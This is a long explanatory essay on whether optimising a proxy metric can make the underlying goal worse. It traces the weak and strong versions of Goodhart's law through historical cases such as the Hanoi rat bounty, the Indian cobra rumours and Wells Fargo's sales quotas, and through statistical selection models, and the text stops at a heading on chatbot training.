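# Can optimising a metric make the underlying goal worse? The strong version of Goodhart's law and its evidence

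## The weak and the strong claim, and how to tell them apart

Goodhart's law is an adage usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made a narrower remark about monetary policy in 1975. Writers now apply it to school tests, hospital waiting times, citation counts, sales quotas and the training of machine-learning systems. In each of these settings, people have a goal, such as learning or health, but pursue a number that stands in for it, called a metric or proxy, usually because the goal is slow or hard to measure.

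People use Goodhart's law to make two claims, and they often switch between them without noticing. The weak claim is that a metric becomes a poorer guide to the goal once it is a target. The strong claim is that optimising the metric makes the goal itself worse. The weak claim is a reason to read the figures with more suspicion, and the strong claim is also a reason to relax or drop the target.

Suppose a school district starts to pay its schools a bonus for their pupils' results in a yearly test of reading and mathematics. Average scores are 50 with no bonus, 60 with a small bonus and 70 with a large one. Suppose also that somebody has a fair way to find out what the pupils have learned, separate from the test, and can put it on the same scale. Learning might then go in any of four ways (the numbers are invented):

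| | No bonus | Small bonus | Large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores, in every case | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Learning rises less than scores | 50 | 54 | 57 |
| Learning stays flat | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Learning falls from its peak | 50 | 56 | 52 |
| Learning falls below the baseline | 50 | 56 | 44 |

Where learning rises less than scores, teachers have put part of their extra work into teaching the subjects and part into drilling pupils on the format of the questions. Scores rise by twenty points and learning by only seven, so the scores greatly overstate the gain, but the pupils are still better off with the bonus than without it. Where learning stays flat, the teachers may have corrected the answer sheets after the pupils went home, which makes the scores useless as a measure of learning. Both outcomes fit only the weak claim, because the bonus hasn't reduced learning in either case.

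The strong claim covers the two remaining outcomes, which differ in what "worse" means. In a fall from the peak, the goal ends lower than it would under a milder push. Learning reaches 56 with the small bonus but only 52 with the large one, which is still above the 50 of a district without bonuses. In a fall below the baseline, the goal ends lower than it would with no target at all, such as 44 against 50. If learning has fallen to 52, the district should go back to the small bonus, because abolishing bonuses altogether would do harm. If it has fallen to 44, even abolishing them would be an improvement.

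### From Goodhart's remark to the adage

Goodhart was writing about attempts to steer the British economy through the money supply. He wrote that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. The economics writer Dan Davies explains in *goodhart as epistemologist* that the money supply had moved in fairly steady relation to economic activity and prices, which the government cared about. When officials targeted the money supply to influence activity and prices, the relation broke down. Goodhart's remark is only the weak claim, because a regularity can collapse and leave prices better, worse or much the same.

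The American psychologist Donald Campbell came close to the strong claim at about the same time. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a paper on how to evaluate government programmes, he wrote that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He called these "pessimistic laws", and later writers combined them into one, Campbell's law. Campbell had presented a version of the paper at a conference in Hungary in May 1974, so his laws may well predate Goodhart's.

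Campbell also used the school example. He thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators as long as teachers taught normally and aimed at general competence. Once scores become the goal of teaching, he wrote, they "lose their value as indicators of educational status", which is the weak claim, and they also "distort the educational process in undesirable ways", which is the strong claim or close to it. Campbell did not say what he was comparing the distorted process with, and a school could distort its teaching that way and still, on balance, teach more than it did before. He took the evidence for his laws seriously but called it "predominantly anecdotal".

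The familiar wording appeared twenty years later and omitted the distorted process. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, gave Goodhart's law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern cited Hoskin in a 1997 paper on audit in British universities and wrote the version now widely quoted. Her example was an examination, which becomes worse at distinguishing between students' performances the more a good result is expected. The example is not about whether the students learn less.

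Davies objects that as Goodhart's sentence was reworded, "statistical regularity" became "measure", and a point about proxies became a point about targets in general, which Davies thinks is plainly false. A thermostat both measures and targets the temperature, and the temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat is there to control. The number of smallpox infections is likewise a good measure of progress against smallpox, however hard a government tries to reduce it. Davies adds in a later post, *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, that Goodhart was one of the international advisers on New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, which began modern inflation targeting, so Goodhart cannot have been opposed to targets. On this reading, the trouble starts when people target something they believe is related to the goal because it is easier to measure, and what critics call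 teaching to the test should be called "not testing for the outcomes you want".

Davies is right about the wording, and his remedy of aiming at the thing itself is sound when that thing is easy to count. But it probably applies to fewer cases than he suggests. One reader replied under the later post that nobody can count all smallpox cases, only those detected or reported, and that an official can lower that figure by testing less. Another doubted that any test could capture what people want from education at the scale of a modern society. Even a much better test would still measure learning imperfectly.

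### The naming of a strong version

In *Too much efficiency makes everything worse*, Sohl-Dickstein (2022) named the strong claim "the strong version of Goodhart's law", observing that people often discussed the phenomenon but did not seem to have a word for it. Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher, based the idea on overfitting, in which a system fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. As he describes it, the proxy and the goal first improve together, then the goal stalls, and then the goal declines while the proxy keeps improving.

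That is a fall from the peak, but Sohl-Dickstein's verbal statement of the law goes further. He first says that when a measure is optimised effectively, "the thing it is designed to measure will grow worse", without saying what it will be worse than. He then says it will be "much worse than if you had done nothing at all", which is a fall below the baseline. A curve that rises and then declines is not enough to show this, since it may level off well above its starting point. He also applies the law to schools, and expects testing to push them towards teaching pupils to test well at the expense of broadly useful skills. He offers no data for this, and calls his list of social examples "possibly facile".

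El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, drew a line between weak and strong in mathematical terms. They write the metric as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the discrepancy between the two. Someone ranks a large set of options by M, perhaps job candidates or research papers, and throws away all but the top fraction α. Shrinking α from a tenth to a hundredth to a thousandth is a way of raising the optimisation pressure, meaning how hard one pursues the metric. El-Mhamdi and Hoang then look at the correlation between M and G among the options that remain:

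- If the correlation drops to about zero, they speak of a weak Goodhart's law. Choosing more strictly is useless, and the goal levels off.
- If it turns negative, they speak of a strong Goodhart's law. Choosing more strictly now does harm, because the options with the very highest scores tend to be worse than those just below them.

Which of these happens depends on how often very large discrepancies occur. In their strong law, harm means a fall from the peak. Options that survive a very strict selection can be worse than those that survive a milder one and still be better than an option drawn at random. They use a separate term, "infinite Goodhart", for a constructed worst case in which the goal's expected value falls without limit, and so below any baseline.

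*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) later changed the definition of the strong law. Under its definition, the law is strong when the goal approaches its lowest possible value as the pressure rises, which takes it below the baseline as well as the peak. The paper also adds a "benign" case, in which the correlation between metric and goal among the top options fades to zero, as the weak claim says, but the goal keeps rising towards its maximum. In that case, the metric can't be used to tell the best options from one another, but choosing by it as strictly as possible still serves the goal well. The weak claim can therefore be fully true while the strong claim is false.

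### Four ways for a metric and a goal to come apart

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sorted the causes of Goodhart effects into four variants in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, before anyone had formalised the strong version. They define a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing "a collapse of the statistical relationship" between the goal and the proxy. This is again the weak claim, although they mention that optimising further may be harmful as well as ineffective. The four variants explain why the relationship collapses, but leave open how much damage follows.

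The regressional variant comes from noise. If a test score is ability plus luck, a school that picks the twenty highest scorers for a special class is selecting partly for luck, and those pupils will tend to do a little worse on a second test. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any inexact metric. The effect is mild, since the twenty pupils are still abler, on average, than the rest.

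In the extremal variant, optimising the metric pushes the system into a range where the metric's usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. One example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it can handle. An engineer who has learned from ordinary days how measured wind speed relates to damage will underestimate the damage from a storm.

The causal variant arises when the person in charge intervenes and thereby changes the relationship between the metric and the goal. For example, the results of two tests may go together partly because some pupils are good at taking tests. A teacher who trains the whole class in test-taking changes one of the traits behind both results, which will probably weaken the link between them. Manheim and Garrabrant write that the overall outcome need not be worse than if the teacher had done nothing, though an extreme intervention can be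 less effective than a moderate one. In the school district example, this means the outcome may fall from its peak but need not fall below the baseline.

The adversarial variant needs a second party with its own aims. In the standard example, British authorities in colonial India supposedly offered a bounty for dead cobras, some people bred cobras to collect it, and the country ended up with more cobras than before. This is the only one of the four illustrations in which the goal clearly ends up below the baseline, and the only one that Manheim and Garrabrant hedge with the word "supposed".

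### What could make the goal fall

For the strong claim to hold, pursuing the metric must damage the goal or take something away from it. Noise in the metric gives no reason to expect this. Sohl-Dickstein notes that the optimiser's curse, the tendency of the best-scoring option to have an inflated score, explains a widening gap between proxy and goal but not why the goal would get worse in absolute terms. Gaming, which means raising the metric by actions that do not serve the goal, is not enough either. For example, a teacher who corrects pupils' answer sheets raises their scores without changing what they know.

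The literature offers several possible mechanisms. Effort diversion is the movement of time or resources from unmeasured parts of the goal to measured ones. The economist Derek Neal remarks in slides on education policy that instruction time in schools is roughly fixed, so "coaching replaces teaching". Surrogation happens when people come to think of the metric as the goal itself, as when a head teacher treats the score as if it were the learning and stops noticing whatever the test leaves out. Crowding out happens when a reward or a measurement weakens a person's own wish to do the task, as when a teacher who used to stay late for a struggling pupil begins to ask whether it will count. The methods used to raise the metric can also have harmful side effects, as when months of drill leave children sick of reading.

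All of these are plausible, but none of them establishes how large the loss is. A bonus may divert an hour a week from history but also lead a school that was teaching very little to teach more. The net effect on learning could be positive or negative, and we can only find out by measuring it.

### What a test of the strong claim needs

A study of the strong claim needs a measure of the goal that is independent of the targeted metric. If researchers know only that scores rose from 50 to 70, they cannot tell any of the four outcomes apart. In education, they usually look at scores on a different, lower-stakes test. *Better Tests Don't Guarantee Better Instruction*, an article from the American educators' association ASCD, argues that if the dramatic gains some states report were real, their pupils should show similar gains on other measures, and they do not appear to. Such a finding strongly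 supports the weak claim but not the strong one, which requires the other measure to fall. Even a decline would need careful interpretation, because pupils may not try hard on a test that has no consequences for them.

The independent measure also has to cover enough of the goal. Suppose reading improves under the bonus and music gets worse. Whether education as a whole has got worse depends on how much one thinks music is worth compared with reading, and measurement cannot settle that. A researcher who measures only music will find a decline and may report it as a case of the strong claim, although it shows only a loss in one part of the goal.

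Telling the claims apart also requires a baseline of what would have happened without the target, which can differ greatly from what happened the year before. If learning was rising anyway and would have reached 55, a district that ends at 52 has fallen below its baseline, although its pupils know more than they used to. If a recession was lowering learning everywhere, a district can end lower than it began and still have gained from the bonus. In the paper that contains his laws, Campbell argued that evaluators should assign people to programmes at random far more often than they did. Where administrators would not accept a lottery, he recommended admitting people strictly by a score, so that researchers could compare those on either side of the cut-off.

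Comparing one target with no target can reveal a fall below the baseline, but detecting a fall from the peak requires at least two strengths of the same target. A study that compares mild and severe pressure without a target-free group may find that the severe version is worse than the mild one, but it cannot show whether people would have been better off without either. Much loose talk about the strong claim comes from treating evidence of one kind of fall as proof of the other.

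Finally, the follow-up has to be long enough. If the goal improves for a while before it declines, a study that stops after the first year will show only the improvement. Neglect of an unmeasured subject may take several years to show in pupils' abilities, and teachers may remain less interested in their work after the bonus that caused this has ended. Early harm can also fade once teachers get used to a new test, so a short study can overstate harm as well as miss it.

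Long studies lose more people from some groups than from others, a problem Campbell knew at first hand. He described a university programme that worked with underprivileged children in the summers from the age of twelve and later tried to trace both the participants and a comparison group. The researchers had more recent addresses for the participants, who also answered more of the letters, out of gratitude. Campbell and his colleagues tried to make the groups comparable by deliberately collecting worse data on the participants. They ran an extra follow-up through an unrelated agency, using five-year-old addresses for everyone and questions that did not mention the programme. He called it an "unpromising example" of the sort of invention the field needed.

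## Famous cases and what the records show

People who believe the strong claim usually support it with a story. Four of the most popular are about rat tails in Hanoi, cobras in Delhi, a Soviet nail factory and sales quotas at the American bank Wells Fargo. Such a case might show that people gamed the metric, that the target harmed some people, or that the goal fell below its baseline. Showing that the goal fell below its baseline requires measuring the goal itself, and in three of the four cases there is no sign that anybody did.

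### The Hanoi rat tails

In 1902 the French authorities in Hanoi feared that plague would arrive from southern China, and they knew that rat fleas spread it. Rats had moved into the city's new sewers, where they had no predators. The city offered a small bounty for each dead rat but asked catchers to bring only the tails, to avoid having thousands of carcasses at city hall. The metric was the number of tails, and the goal was to reduce plague by reducing the number of rats.

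The historian Michael Vann told Gilbert (2018), in *Interview with Michael G. Vann*, that he found a file in the French colonial archives marked "destruction of animals in the city". It held 100 to 120 sheets of daily totals of rats killed, with little explanation. Over several years he filled in the rest from memoirs, medical records and other archives. After about three months of the bounty, officials noticed live rats without tails. They then found farms outside the city where people raised rats for the bounty, and a black market that brought rats in from all over northern Vietnam. Vann told Franceschini, in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, that some people cut off the tails and released the rats so that they could breed.

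This is good evidence of gaming, but it does not show that Hanoi ended up with more rats. The daily counts of dead rats began in the hundreds in April, reached 7,442 on 19 May and 20,114 on 12 June, and had dwindled to nothing by the last sheet in July. The rise could mean more rats, more hunters or more rat farms, and the fall could mean that rats had become scarce or that people had stopped hunting them.

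It is unclear whether the bounty produced these totals. When the radio programme Freakonomics interviewed Vann, its producer attributed them to exterminators the French had hired to go into the sewers, and said the bounty came later, because the exterminators had failed. In the interview with Franceschini, the sewer workers go on strike almost at once, and the hundreds of thousands of kills come from the bounty. If the first account is right, the best-known numbers in the story had nothing to do with the bounty.

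The farms may well have increased the number of rats, but nobody seems to have counted live rats before or after. Vann says the authorities eventually found quarantine, burning belongings and seizing corpses more effective. That suggests the bounty was a poor way to fight plague, but not that it made plague worse.

### The Delhi cobras

In *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze* (2024), the journalist Ayesha Le Breton found little evidence that the cobra story is true, and Manheim and Garrabrant hedged it with "supposed". The story is usually set in Delhi. In the version that Vikas Mehrotra, a finance professor, told on Freakonomics, the administration cancelled its bounty on cobras after people began to farm them. The farmers then released their now worthless cobras, which made the problem worse "by a few orders of magnitude". The German economist Horst Siebert coined the term "cobra effect"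 from the story in 2001.

Snake bounties did exist in British India. *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, by the Friends of Snakes Society, traces them through old newspapers and government papers. In 1872 the Madras Presidency, a province in the south, began to pay two annas for every venomous snake. People killed 74 for the reward in March 1872 and 425,057 in March 1873. In May 1873, after paying out £15,728 in a year, the government halved the rate and restricted it to cobras. That September a newspaper reported an allegation that some people "used to breed cobras on purpose to get the rewards". The writer doubted it, because the province had so much wild scrub that the supply of snakes to catch seemed unlimited.

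Officials took up the rumour anyway. In 1877 the Bombay government argued against raising its rewards because this would put "a premium on breeding" snakes, but it cited no case of anyone doing so. Ten years later it consulted the Bombay Natural History Society, whose secretary called breeding in captivity "highly improbable". He thought the rumour came from people who collected wild eggs and kept them until they hatched, a practice he wanted to encourage. Sir Joseph Fayrer, a senior medical official at the India Office, wrote in 1891 that breeding venomous snakes would never pay because they grew so slowly. Fayrer favoured bounties, so he had a reason to play down the objection, but he also knew the subject well.

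The allegation reached Parliament in 1907, when an MP named Rees asked whether India should stop paying rewards that encouraged snake charmers to breed snakes (Hansard, 1907). The minister neither confirmed nor denied the breeding. He replied that the whole of India usually spent no more than £200 a year on the rewards, too little to justify interfering.

None of these records is about Delhi, and the Friends of Snakes Society found no documented breeding operation or prosecution anywhere. It concludes that the story "almost certainly never happened", which goes a little further than its evidence. Delhi was then part of the Punjab, where the government paid two annas a snake, so a bounty may well have applied there, and small frauds often go unrecorded. But the strong claim requires that people released the snakes and that snake numbers then grew, and the society found no contemporary source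 for either.

The British Library's *Destruction of Venomous Snakes in India* (2012) describes how Dr Edward Nicholson, an official in Bangalore, tested a reward of eight annas per cobra there in 1873. Villagers brought him up to twenty cobras at a time, but far fewer once he cut the reward to three annas. Nicholson concluded that a low reward would make no perceptible difference to the number of cobras. He thought a high one would lead people to fetch cobras from distant places and keep them alive until they could sell them, and that cobras would be "nearly as plentiful as ever in Bangalore". He expected a bounty to waste the government's money and leave the number of cobras about the same, which fits only the weak claim.

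Even in the legend, the harm comes from cancelling the bounty. The extra cobras stayed on the farms as long as the government paid for them. An official who scrapped a bounty because of the story would be repeating the harmful step, although people usually tell the story as a warning against bounties.

### The Soviet nails

In the usual telling, planners gave a Soviet nail factory a quota for the number of nails, and it made huge quantities of tiny, useless ones. When they changed the quota to weight, the factory made a few enormous ones. The metric was the number or weight of nails, and the goal was a supply of nails that builders could use.

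The earliest traced printed source for the nail factory story is a cartoon in *Krokodil*, a Soviet satirical magazine, usually dated to 1954. It shows a single gigantic nail hanging from a crane. A worker asks who needs it, and the manager says it doesn't matter because the factory has fulfilled its plan. In 1957 the American magazine *Newsweek* told a similar story as fact, set in Kuibyshev, on the Volga. In this version, the manager first met his quota by making only small nails. When builders reported a shortage of large ones, the planners switched the quota to weight, and he made only large nails. He never made medium ones. The passage names the city but not the manager, the year or a source. *Newsweek* may have mistaken a joke for news, or the cartoonist may have exaggerated a real factory.

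Soviet factories did distort their production to meet quotas. A chemical equipment factory in Tambov avoided switching to better models because they were lighter and planners measured its output by weight. A shoe factory reportedly made 100,000 pairs for young boys, instead of men's shoes in a range of sizes, because it could get more pairs out of its leather. But planners usually set production quotas in roubles at fixed prices, not by weight or number.

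If the Kuibyshev story is true in every detail, it shows gaming, and also effort diversion, since the factory neglected the nail sizes that counted least towards its quota. It does not show that the quota left builders with fewer usable nails than they would have had without it. It is hard to say what a factory in a planned economy would have done without a quota.

### The Wells Fargo sales quotas

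The Wells Fargo case is the best documented of the four. In September 2016 the bank settled with the Los Angeles City Attorney, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. It agreed to pay $185 million over sales practices that had pushed thousands of workers to open as many as 2.1 million accounts without customers' permission, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*.

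The bank's independent directors then commissioned a law firm to investigate, and it interviewed 100 people and searched more than 35 million documents. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) blames the sales targets and the pressure to meet them. The metric was the number of products, such as current accounts and credit cards, that branch staff sold each year. The goal, roughly, was lasting business from customers who wanted those products. Senior managers kept demanding growth after regional leaders told them the targets were too high. In Los Angeles and Arizona, some bosses called their staff several times a day to check on sales. Employees who broke the rules mostly blamed this pressure, and less often bonuses. The bank dismissed about 5,300 people for violations.

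The retail bank's senior managers knew that many of the new accounts were low quality. They tolerated them because they worried that stricter checks would also reduce sales of products that customers did use. They thought that accepting some waste would help the bank achieve its underlying goal.

The investigation was not neutral, because the four directors who ran it had a motive to blame the retail bank's managers rather than the board. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, called it only nominally independent. The four were about to stand for re-election, and a leading adviser to shareholders had recommended voting against all of them. One of them chaired the board's Risk Committee, as a background paper for the California State Assembly noted. Their motive matters a good deal for the findings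 on who knew what, but probably less for the figures on accounts.

Those figures come from a consulting firm that calculated the share of new current and savings accounts that received more than a trivial deposit. An account that stays empty may be one the customer never wanted. The share fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, while the targets became harder to meet. It rose again once growth in the targets slowed in 2013, and passed 95% by 2016. Allegations of misconduct rose from 2007 to a peak at the end of 2013, then fell.

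This is the only one of the four cases with anything like a measure of the goal at different strengths of the target. The apparent fall from the peak may not be a real one, though, because the share of accounts in use can fall while the number in use rises. To use invented numbers, if staff open 100 accounts and customers use 90% of them, 90 are in use. If harder targets lead staff to open 130 and customers use 78%, about 101 are in use. The bank would then have more accounts that people wanted, as well as many more that they didn't. The recovery after 2013 is also hard to interpret, because the bank began to police misconduct more closely at about the time it moderated the targets. The 2005 figure is not a baseline either, because the bank was already setting sales goals then.

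The case firmly establishes harm to some people. Customers had accounts they never agreed to, and thousands of employees lost their jobs. The directors also write of "extraordinary damage" to the bank's reputation. They did not try to assess whether quotas left customers as a whole worse off, or the bank itself over the decades in which it profited from this way of selling.

### A bounty with a population count

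Freakonomics also covered a less famous bounty for which someone did measure the pest population. In 2007 the American army base at Fort Benning, in Georgia, began to pay hunters $40 for the tail of each wild pig. Robert Holtfreter, a doctoral student in wildlife science, was already trapping the pigs and tracking them by GPS, which let him estimate that there were about 1,000 when the bounty began. A year and a half later, hunters had reported more than 1,000 kills, but his data showed that the population had grown.

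Some of the reports looked false. One listed thirty kills on a sandy hill where the army drove tanks, and a local meat processor recalled calls from people who wanted to buy tails. Such cheating explains why the tail count exceeded the number of pigs hunters killed, but not why the pig population grew. The bait is a likelier cause of that growth. The base gave hunters cafeteria leftovers to use as bait, including steaks and dinner rolls. Hunters would shoot three or four pigs out of a group of fifteen or twenty, and the rest ate well, bred, and learned to run at the sound of tyres on gravel.

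The Fort Benning case has a mechanism, a measure of the goal and a change in the wrong direction. It doesn't establish that the bounty made the outcome worse than the baseline, because a drought was ending at the same time and pigs would have found more food anyway. The study had no similar base without a bounty, which would have helped to separate the two causes. The bounty ended after three years and about $125,000 in payments.

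### What cases can and cannot prove

A single well-documented case is enough to show that something can happen. The Wells Fargo case showed that staff at a large, closely regulated bank would open false accounts to meet a quota. Cases also show how the damage happens, often in more detail than a statistical study would. For example, a researcher who had only the tail counts and pig estimates from Fort Benning would probably not have thought to consider the dinner rolls.

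A case can't show how often such things happen, because of the way cases become known. Vann picked his file for its odd title. He published an article about the rats in 2003 and assumed that a few dozen colleagues had read it. Then a Freakonomics producer looking for more examples of the cobra effect found him. Vann told Franceschini that he had never heard of "perverse incentives" until the programme called, and that economists and business journalists began to cite the article afterwards. *Proxy failure*, a set of university slides by von Gaudecker and Stenhammar, now uses Hanoi as the opening example for Goodhart's law. Most of these people chose the case because the bounty had backfired, and the producer would have had no use for a bounty that reduced the number of rats.

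Famous cases do not show how often targets do harm. Suppose that ten out of a thousand targets backfire spectacularly, and that all ten become famous. Someone who knows only those ten will think that targets generally backfire. But the same ten stories might circulate if five hundred targets had done harm, with most of the harm too dull to retell, such as a teacher gradually dropping history to make time for test practice. Collecting more stories does not help, because the collector still does not know how many targets there were in total. To estimate the rate, researchers would have to choose which targets to study before knowing how any of them turned out.

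## Statistical models of choosing by an imperfect metric

The famous cases rarely include a good measure of the goal, but in a mathematical model researchers set the true value of each option themselves. They can then increase the optimisation pressure as far as they like and see exactly what happens to the goal, although the result is only as reliable as their assumptions.

In the simplest models, the metric is again M = G + ξ, and selection keeps only the options in a large pool whose M reaches a threshold. A higher threshold means more optimisation pressure. The strong claim is about the expected goal, which is the average G of the options that remain. Raising the threshold doesn't change any option's G, so it can lower the expected goal only by changing which options remain.

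### Why the largest errors matter most

The results depend heavily on the tail of the discrepancy, which is how quickly very large values become rare. In a normal distribution (the bell curve), they become rare extremely fast, and a value at least five standard deviations above the average turns up about once in 3.5 million draws. They become rare much more slowly under a power law, which statisticians describe as having a heavy tail. For example, if the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³, doubling x makes exceeding it only eight times less likely.

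Suppose an employer interviews a large pool of applicants, half of them good (G = 1) and half bad (G = 0). The interview score is G plus a random discrepancy that is independent of G. The table shows the share of good applicants among those who reach each score. It covers a normal discrepancy with a standard deviation of 1, an exponential one with a mean of 1, and the power law just described.

| Score needed | Normal | Exponential | Power law |
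|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 66% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 58% |

A good applicant needs one point less luck than a bad one to reach the same score, and the tail of the luck distribution determines how much that point matters. Under the normal distribution, four points of luck are about 110 times as common as five, so almost everyone who scores 5 is good. Under the exponential distribution, each extra point of luck is about 2.7 times rarer than the last, however high the threshold, so the mix of good and bad applicants stops changing as the threshold rises. Under the power law, a point matters a lot at low scores and very little at high ones. Anyone who scores 10 has been extremely lucky, and bad applicants are that lucky nearly as often as good ones.

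El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove general versions of these results. When the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed, the correlation between M and G among the top options approaches zero very slowly as selection gets stricter. By their formula, going from the top millionth of options to the top trillionth reduces the correlation by only about a third. The expected value of G keeps rising.

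In the exponential case, the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The expected value of the goal rises to a plateau, which is close to the maximum if the discrepancy is small. In an example where the standard deviation of the discrepancy is 1/256 of the goal's, the plateau is at about 0.99. With a power-law discrepancy and the same bounded goal, the expected value rises, then falls sharply and ends at the average of the whole pool, which is no better or worse than picking at random.

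If the goal also has a heavy tail, the result depends on which tail is heavier. When extremely good options are more common than extremely large errors, the correlation among the top options approaches 1, and the metric works better the harder one optimises it. This might be true of choosing start-ups to fund, if the best are worth thousands of times more than the typical one. When the errors have the much heavier tail, the correlation turns negative.

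El-Mhamdi and Hoang also tried a log-normal discrepancy, whose tail is lighter than a power law's but heavier than an exponential's. They could not solve this case mathematically, but their numerical results, which they warn may be unreliable, suggest that the goal rises, falls, and then rises to a new high. Even if the second rise is real, a theorem on heavy tails (described below) implies that the expected goal must eventually return to the pool's average.

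### How selective one may be

El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rule of thumb from their work on thick tails. It can be counterproductive, they suggest, to keep a smaller fraction of the options than

α = √(1/ρ² − 1),

where ρ is the correlation between metric and goal across the whole pool. If the correlation is 0.9, one should keep at least the top 49%. If it is 0.99, one should keep at least 14%. To select the top 1% safely, one would need a correlation of 0.99995, which hardly any test of people could reach.

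These figures apply only to a bounded goal with a power-law discrepancy. If the discrepancy is normal and the correlation is 0.99, then under the paper's guideline selection can be as strict as about one in 50 billion before the metric stops distinguishing well between the top options, and the expected goal keeps rising even after that. When both goal and discrepancy follow power laws, the harm can also start only at much stricter selection. In one of the paper's examples, the rule sets the limit at one option in 256, but the goal began to fall only at about one in four million.

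The rule is also only approximate in the case it was made for. The underlying theorem includes a factor that depends on the exact tail (about 2.2 for the tail in the paper's graphs). It holds only when the discrepancy is very small compared with the goal, but at a correlation of 0.9 the discrepancy is nearly half as large. An employer with a good test and ordinary errors who refused to select more strictly than the top half of applicants would be ignoring useful information.

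*Whether or Where?* (2026) supports the general pattern with simulations that pick the highest-scoring of up to 512 candidates, using errors of different shapes and six correlations between metric and goal. With normal errors, the chosen candidate's goal value never began to fall as the number of candidates grew. With a heavy-tailed error, it began to fall at all six correlations, and a higher correlation only changed where the decline began and made it milder. An error with a tail only slightly heavier than normal caused no decline within 512 candidates, because a heavy tail does harm only when selection is strict enough to reach it.

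### Why independence protects the baseline

In every case so far, the expected goal has stayed at or above the average of the whole pool. This has to happen whenever the discrepancy is independent of the goal, meaning that good and bad options draw their errors from the same distribution. The proof takes two lines:

1. An option with goal g passes the threshold t with probability P(ξ ≥ t − g), which never gets smaller as g gets larger.
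2. Selection therefore never favours lower values of G over higher ones, so E[G | M ≥ t] ≥ E[G].

*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a technical post by Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas, sets this proof as an exercise and concludes that, given independence, optimisation never produces a plan worse than a random one. Under independence, the goal can therefore fall from its peak but not below its baseline, however heavy the tail. If selecting by a metric does leave the goal below its baseline, either bad options tend to have larger errors or using the metric changes the options.

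### When bad options have the largest errors

Gaming is an obvious way for the discrepancy to depend on the goal. Suppose an employer has 100 candidates:

| Candidates | Goal (G) | Metric (M) |
|---|---|---|
| 45 weak | 2 | 2 |
| 45 strong | 6 | 6 |
| 10 gamers | 0 | 8 |

The metric is exactly right about 90 of the 100 candidates. Across all 100, its correlation with the goal is about 0.43, so an employer who checked it would find that higher scores tend to go with better work. The average goal value is 3.6. If the employer keeps everyone who scores 6 or more, 45 strong candidates and 10 gamers remain, and the average rises to 4.9. If the employer keeps only those who score 8, all of them are gamers, and the average falls to 0. The strictest cutoff therefore gives a worse result than keeping everyone, although no candidate has got worse.

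The same thing can happen without any deceit. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, with a standard deviation of $100. Each estimate is right on average, but someone who takes the action with the highest estimate will choose a bad one about nine times in ten. That yields about −$17 on average, compared with −$5 for choosing at random. *Whether or Where?* also found in simulations that choosing the top scorer could be worse than choosing at random when the size of the error varied between candidates. In one such case, the metric's rank accuracy, a measure of how well it orders the candidates, was still 0.83.

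El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that optimising a metric can make the goal worse even when the metric is equally precise for good and bad options. In their construction, the discrepancy between metric and goal has an average of zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is slightly heavier for worse options. At very high thresholds, nearly every option that passes does so because of an enormous error, and such errors are most common among the worst options. As the threshold rises, the expected goal value of the options that pass falls without limit. The theorem shows that such harm is possible, but it is not evidence that real metrics have this structure.

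Making a metric more accurate can make the results of selecting by it worse. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) starts with a normally distributed goal and a normally distributed error that has the same distribution for every option. Raising the selection threshold then increases the expected goal value without limit. The paper next removes the error for all options more than one standard deviation from the average. The best options now score exactly their true value, while options closer to the average can still score well above theirs. At very high thresholds, almost all the selected options are within one standard deviation of the average, and the expected goal value ends up no more than one standard deviation above it.

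A discrepancy that depends on the goal does not always do harm, though. If the metric and the goal are jointly normal and positively correlated, the option with the highest metric is still the best choice, as Arbital notes, crediting Scott Garrabrant. Choosing by the metric does worse than the baseline only if the errors favour bad options strongly enough to outweigh the higher scores that good options get from being good.

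### A simulated recommender

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user. Each item is represented by a number, and the user is more satisfied the closer that number is to their current taste. The user's taste starts at 0.2 but drifts towards what they have seen. After each item, the user says only whether they would have preferred a larger or a smaller number, and the algorithm moves in that direction. The candidate algorithms differ in how big a step they take.

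The goal is the user's total satisfaction over 100 rounds. The metric is the same total, calculated as if the user's taste drifted much more slowly than it does. Someone who tested the algorithms with this metric would underestimate how much the recommendations change the user's taste.

Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the correlation between metric and goal was 0.8. The best algorithm scored 56,539 on the goal, while the one with the highest metric scored 986, less than 2% as much. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not report the average goal score of all the candidates, so it is unclear whether the algorithm chosen by the metric was worse than one picked at random.

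The size of the loss also depends heavily on how El-Mhamdi and Hoang score satisfaction. A single perfect match between item and taste would earn 100,000 points, more than the best algorithm collected in all 100 rounds, and the points fall steeply as the match gets worse, so a few near-perfect matches probably determine the ranking. If the points fell more gradually, the gap might be much smaller. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that the example is not compelling evidence that Goodhart's law applies in practice.

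### Heavy tails and the training of chatbots

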